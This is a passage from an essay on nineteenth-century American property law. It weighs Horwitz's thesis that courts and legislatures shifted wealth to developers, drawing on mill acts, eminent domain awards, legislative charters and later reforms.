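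People outside the company may also have gained. Wahl argues that competition forces businesses to pass savings on to their customers, and that the passengers on Louisville's Main Street were probably poorer than the property owners there. Both suggestions are reasonable, though she has no figures on the passengers' incomes. Competition puts less pressure on a business to pass on savings that come from having one good site. A mill with the best waterfall in the valley sells its cloth at the same price as a rival that has to buy coal, so its owner can keep whatever he saves by flooding a meadow cheaply.

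Evidence on what companies paid for land is scarce. According to Wahl, the historian Tony Freyer studied local records of transportation companies and found that they used eminent domain but did not get land at especially favorable prices. But Scheiber's *Property Law, Expropriation, and Resource Allocation by Government* (1973) reports frequent one-dollar awards in Illinois, after juries had subtracted a railroad's benefits, and six-cent awards that caused a scandal in New York. Scheiber explains that nobody has put a total on the subsidy because comparing awards with market prices would be a huge job and out-of-court settlements are hard to interpret. A settlement for $200 might mean that the offer was fair, or that the owner could not afford to fight for $300.

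### Did judges intend it?

Many judges openly considered economic growth. Livingston praised competition between mills in 1805, Robertson wrote about the onward spirit of the age, and Clark put the needs of the coal industry ahead of Mrs. Sanderson's brook. These passages support Horwitz's view that judges used the law as a tool of policy. But a judge can want more mills or railroads without wanting small farmers to bear the losses. To show that judges set out to redistribute wealth, Horwitz needs evidence that they wanted farmers to bear them.

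Horwitz's 1977 book describes the legal profession and the mercantile elite working together to their mutual benefit, but it is vague about who formed this supposed alliance. The New York Review of Books, in a mostly admiring review, complained that he never properly defined which commercial interests gained or which other interests lost. Novick found no account of who decided to promote growth through the courts. Judges came from different backgrounds and included planters and farmers. Wealthy people were often on opposite sides, and planters owned many of the early canals and turnpikes, so a suit over a canal might set one landowner against another.

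The judges also didn't seem to vote as a united group. Kent and Thompson dissented in *Palmer v. Mulligan*. Parker enforced a mill act he disliked. Story stopped the Pawtucket trench owners from expanding and then sided with the old bridge company against its new rival. Wahl repeats a question from the judge and scholar Richard Posner: why would judges discuss economics so openly if they wanted to fool the public? Horwitz could answer that they had less need to hide their reasons before opponents organized. He thought judges became more guarded after 1850, but Clark was as frank in 1886 as Robertson had been in 1839.

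A rule can help industry even if the judges who made it had no interest in doing so. In an 1837 case about a butcher's overloaded wagon, English judges laid down the fellow-servant rule, which stopped workers from suing an employer over injuries that a coworker caused. Novick cites the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, who noted that most of those judges were country gentry with no special sympathy for manufacturers. American factories and railroads later benefited enormously from the rule.

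Wahl argues instead that judges were adapting old, simple principles to harder situations. In her reading, they expected people to protect themselves when they could do so cheaply, for instance by writing a promise into a deed. They turned to flexible rules when a dispute might affect too many people for private bargains to work, which is close to Rose's account of the river cases. Judges could arrive at these rules without thinking like economists. Some scholars argue that people keep suing over a wasteful rule until a court replaces it, because it costs them more than an efficient one would.

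That mechanism depends on who finds it worthwhile to keep suing. Suppose a rule saves a railroad $3,000 a year but costs 100 farmers $50 each, for a net loss of $2,000 a year. No farmer will spend $500 on a lawsuit to recover $50, while the railroad has reason to hire lawyers and defend the rule every time. Repeated lawsuits would then preserve a wasteful rule. The efficiency account also does not easily explain the smoke and water cases, in which Pennsylvania and New York reached opposite results on similar facts. Both results could have been efficient only if the states' circumstances differed in some way that the opinions do not show.

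*Debating the Transformation of American Law*, a later reassessment, still calls Horwitz's argument about economic consequences "compelling". It credits him with asking who gained and who lost, a question Hurst and other earlier historians had not properly addressed, but says that his judges appear "largely unitary and nameless". This assessment seems fair, because his question about consequences remains useful even if his claim of an alliance does not hold up.

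### What legislatures gave away

Legislators left much plainer evidence of their intentions than judges did, because they named the companies they wanted to help and wrote the privileges into charters. Novick calls the mill acts and the grants of public land "frank subsidies" and points out that they came from legislatures.

Scheiber makes eminent domain central to this story. Government had long taken land for roads, forts and drainage, Scheiber writes in *Eminent Domain*, but by 1848 canals, turnpikes, bridges and railroads had greatly increased the number of takings, many of them by private corporations. That year Daniel Webster, representing a Vermont toll bridge company, warned the US Supreme Court that eminent domain could lead to "unlimited despotisms over the private citizens," but he lost the case. An Ohio judge who dissented in a railroad case, *5 Ohio St. 140* (1855), recalled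 that people had once argued "with great force and plausibility" that only the government itself could use the power.

Promoters valued the power to take land because without it they depended on neighboring landholders. A company developing water power at Trenton, New Jersey, reported in 1833 that these neighbors "held the key to its prosperity", according to Scheiber's 1973 article. Scheiber thinks many western enterprises would probably have failed without broad rights to take land. If he is right, the difference between a fair price and what the owner received does not fully measure the subsidy, because some of these businesses would not have existed without it.

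Before the middle of the century, most American laws were special bills that granted favors to particular people, groups or places, according to the economic historians Naomi Lamoreaux and John Joseph Wallis, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about American economic growth* (2020). Political leaders used these bills to reward supporters. Voters turned against the system after several states defaulted on their debts in the early 1840s. Starting with Indiana in 1851, states rewrote their constitutions to ban the most common kinds of special bill. This suggests different winners from the ones Horwitz identified. Under special charters, political connections could matter more than belonging to a merchant class, and a well-connected canal company could ruin an established mill, as Hazen found at Lawrence.

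Scheiber also argues that Horwitz made his thesis seem more credible than it was by leaving out most regulation. State and local governments set the prices that ferries, bakers and chimney sweeps could charge, and inspected goods such as butter and nails. During New York City's 1835 fire, officials destroyed buildings to stop it from spreading, and owners received compensation for the buildings but not their contents. These measures restricted owners' rights to protect public safety or fair dealing, and no developer gained. William Novak, who collected many such rules in his 1996 book *The People's Welfare*, thought regulation might describe the age better than the market does, but Scheiber doubts that regulation was so dominant.

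The courts still share responsibility for these changes. Legislators passed the Massachusetts mill act, but judges decided that it covered a reservoir several miles from the factory. No statute required the New York judges to rule against Palmer or the Pennsylvania judges to leave Mrs. Sanderson without a remedy.

### How property can move without confiscation

A meadow's owner could keep his land but lose much of its value through legal changes that each looked fairly small. No court or legislature had to announce that it was giving one person's land to another.

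Under the mildest change, an owner who could once have stopped a dam received damages instead, and so lost the chance to name his price. How much he lost depended on the jury and on which harms the law allowed it to count. New Hampshire limited the loss by adding 50 percent to every award under its 1868 mill act, and *Whalen* preserved the owner's right to an injunction in New York until 1970. In Massachusetts, owners of existing mills had the best protection, because they could still stop a new dam from flooding their wheels.

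A legislature could shrink the damages further by changing how juries calculated them. When railroad building began, every state let companies subtract the general rise in land values from the compensation they owed landowners. Fleck and Hanssen studied 47 states, counting the Dakotas as one, and found that 39 eventually restricted this practice. The dispute reached the highest court in 36 of those states, and 27 of the courts ruled against the railroads. In the other nine, new statutes or constitutional provisions restricted the practice later, sometimes after decades. Florida, Kansas and Nevada restricted it without a court case. The eight states that never restricted it were mostly in the West, with few people and cheap land.

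This is the best evidence that the political system could stop a gradual transfer, but the losers here were thousands of farmers with land crossed by railroads, who could vote and knew what they were losing. Fleck and Hanssen contrast these landowners with residents evicted by urban renewal in the mid-twentieth century, who had much less political influence. The few households living beside a copper smelter also had little influence. The reforms did not help farmers who had already accepted six cents.

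Redefining injury went further than changing the remedy, because it left the owner with no damages at all. The law did not protect Platt's idle mill, Callender's crumbling walls or the darkened house in Clinton. Long use gave some owners a defense, and owners usually had a better claim if stones or water had physically invaded their land. Other owners had to look outside the courts for help. Massachusetts began compensating owners for lowered streets in 1836, and Illinois extended its constitutional guarantee of compensation to damaged property in 1870. Such reforms came fastest when the harm was common and easy to see, so a constitutional convention was unlikely to take up the problem of a miller who lost three days' water in a dry summer.

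Courts could also describe a taking as regulation. Once Shaw had said that the mill acts merely adjusted the rights of owners along a stream, a factory dam no longer needed to serve a public use. The mill acts still required compensation. Laws protecting health or safety did not, so an owner could receive nothing if a court called the taking regulation. Judges did not always accept this. Scheiber describes *Wynehamer v. People* (1856), in which New York's highest court struck down a liquor law for violating property rights, but the decision was almost unique among state decisions before the Civil War.

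Where the law still recognized a taking of land, a broader meaning of "public" let more private businesses take it. The meaning widened over the century to cover industries that people saw as sources of progress, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *From almshouses to townhouses*. Railroads at least had to carry all passengers and freight at reasonable rates in return. *Public Purpose Doctrine*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the test of what counted as public began as a limit on legislatures. There was wide agreement that the constitution had to restrict how freely they gave private companies the power to take land.

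The public-use requirement had some force. Michigan, Vermont and Georgia rejected mill acts, and according to Scheiber's 1973 article, courts in California and Oregon refused to let strictly private interests take land as freely as Colorado and Idaho did. New York amended its constitution in 1894 to declare farm drainage a public use, so that farmers could run drains across their neighbors' land. The state's highest court soon held that the amendment violated the US Constitution, so even a majority of voters could not always make a use public by declaring it so. Elsewhere, courts mostly deferred to the legislature, and the requirement prevented very few takings.

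The last change happens as people sell their land, without any action by a judge or legislator. Suppose a riverside farm is worth $2,000 when its owner has a right to the stream's full flow, and $1,700 after the courts adopt the reasonable use rule. The owner at the time loses $300. If he sells, the buyer pays $1,700 for a farm with weaker rights and loses nothing. Someone else pays more for the mill upstream because it can now hold back water. After a generation of sales, perhaps none of the river's current owners has lost money from the new rule.

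Wahl uses this reasoning to argue that a low purchase price had already compensated many plaintiffs. In *People v. Kerr* (1863), for example, New York landowners objected to a street railroad outside their lots. The court held that they had either been paid when the city first took land for the street or had later bought their lots at prices that reflected the street's possible uses. This argument works for a buyer who knew the rule, but not for whoever owned the land when the rule changed, who still bears the loss after selling.

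The same sales make the change hard to reverse. If the court restored the natural flow rule, the farm's new owner would gain $300 he had not paid for, and the mill's new owner would lose a right he had bought in good faith. Wisconsin's judges faced a similar problem when they kept a mill act they thought was probably invalid. The fairest time to protect the original owner is before the new rule takes effect. Massachusetts came close to this when it abolished the right to light in 1852. A homeowner whose windows had already had more than twenty years of light could still offer that as evidence of a right, while a neighbor who had just built a house knew he would never acquire that right.
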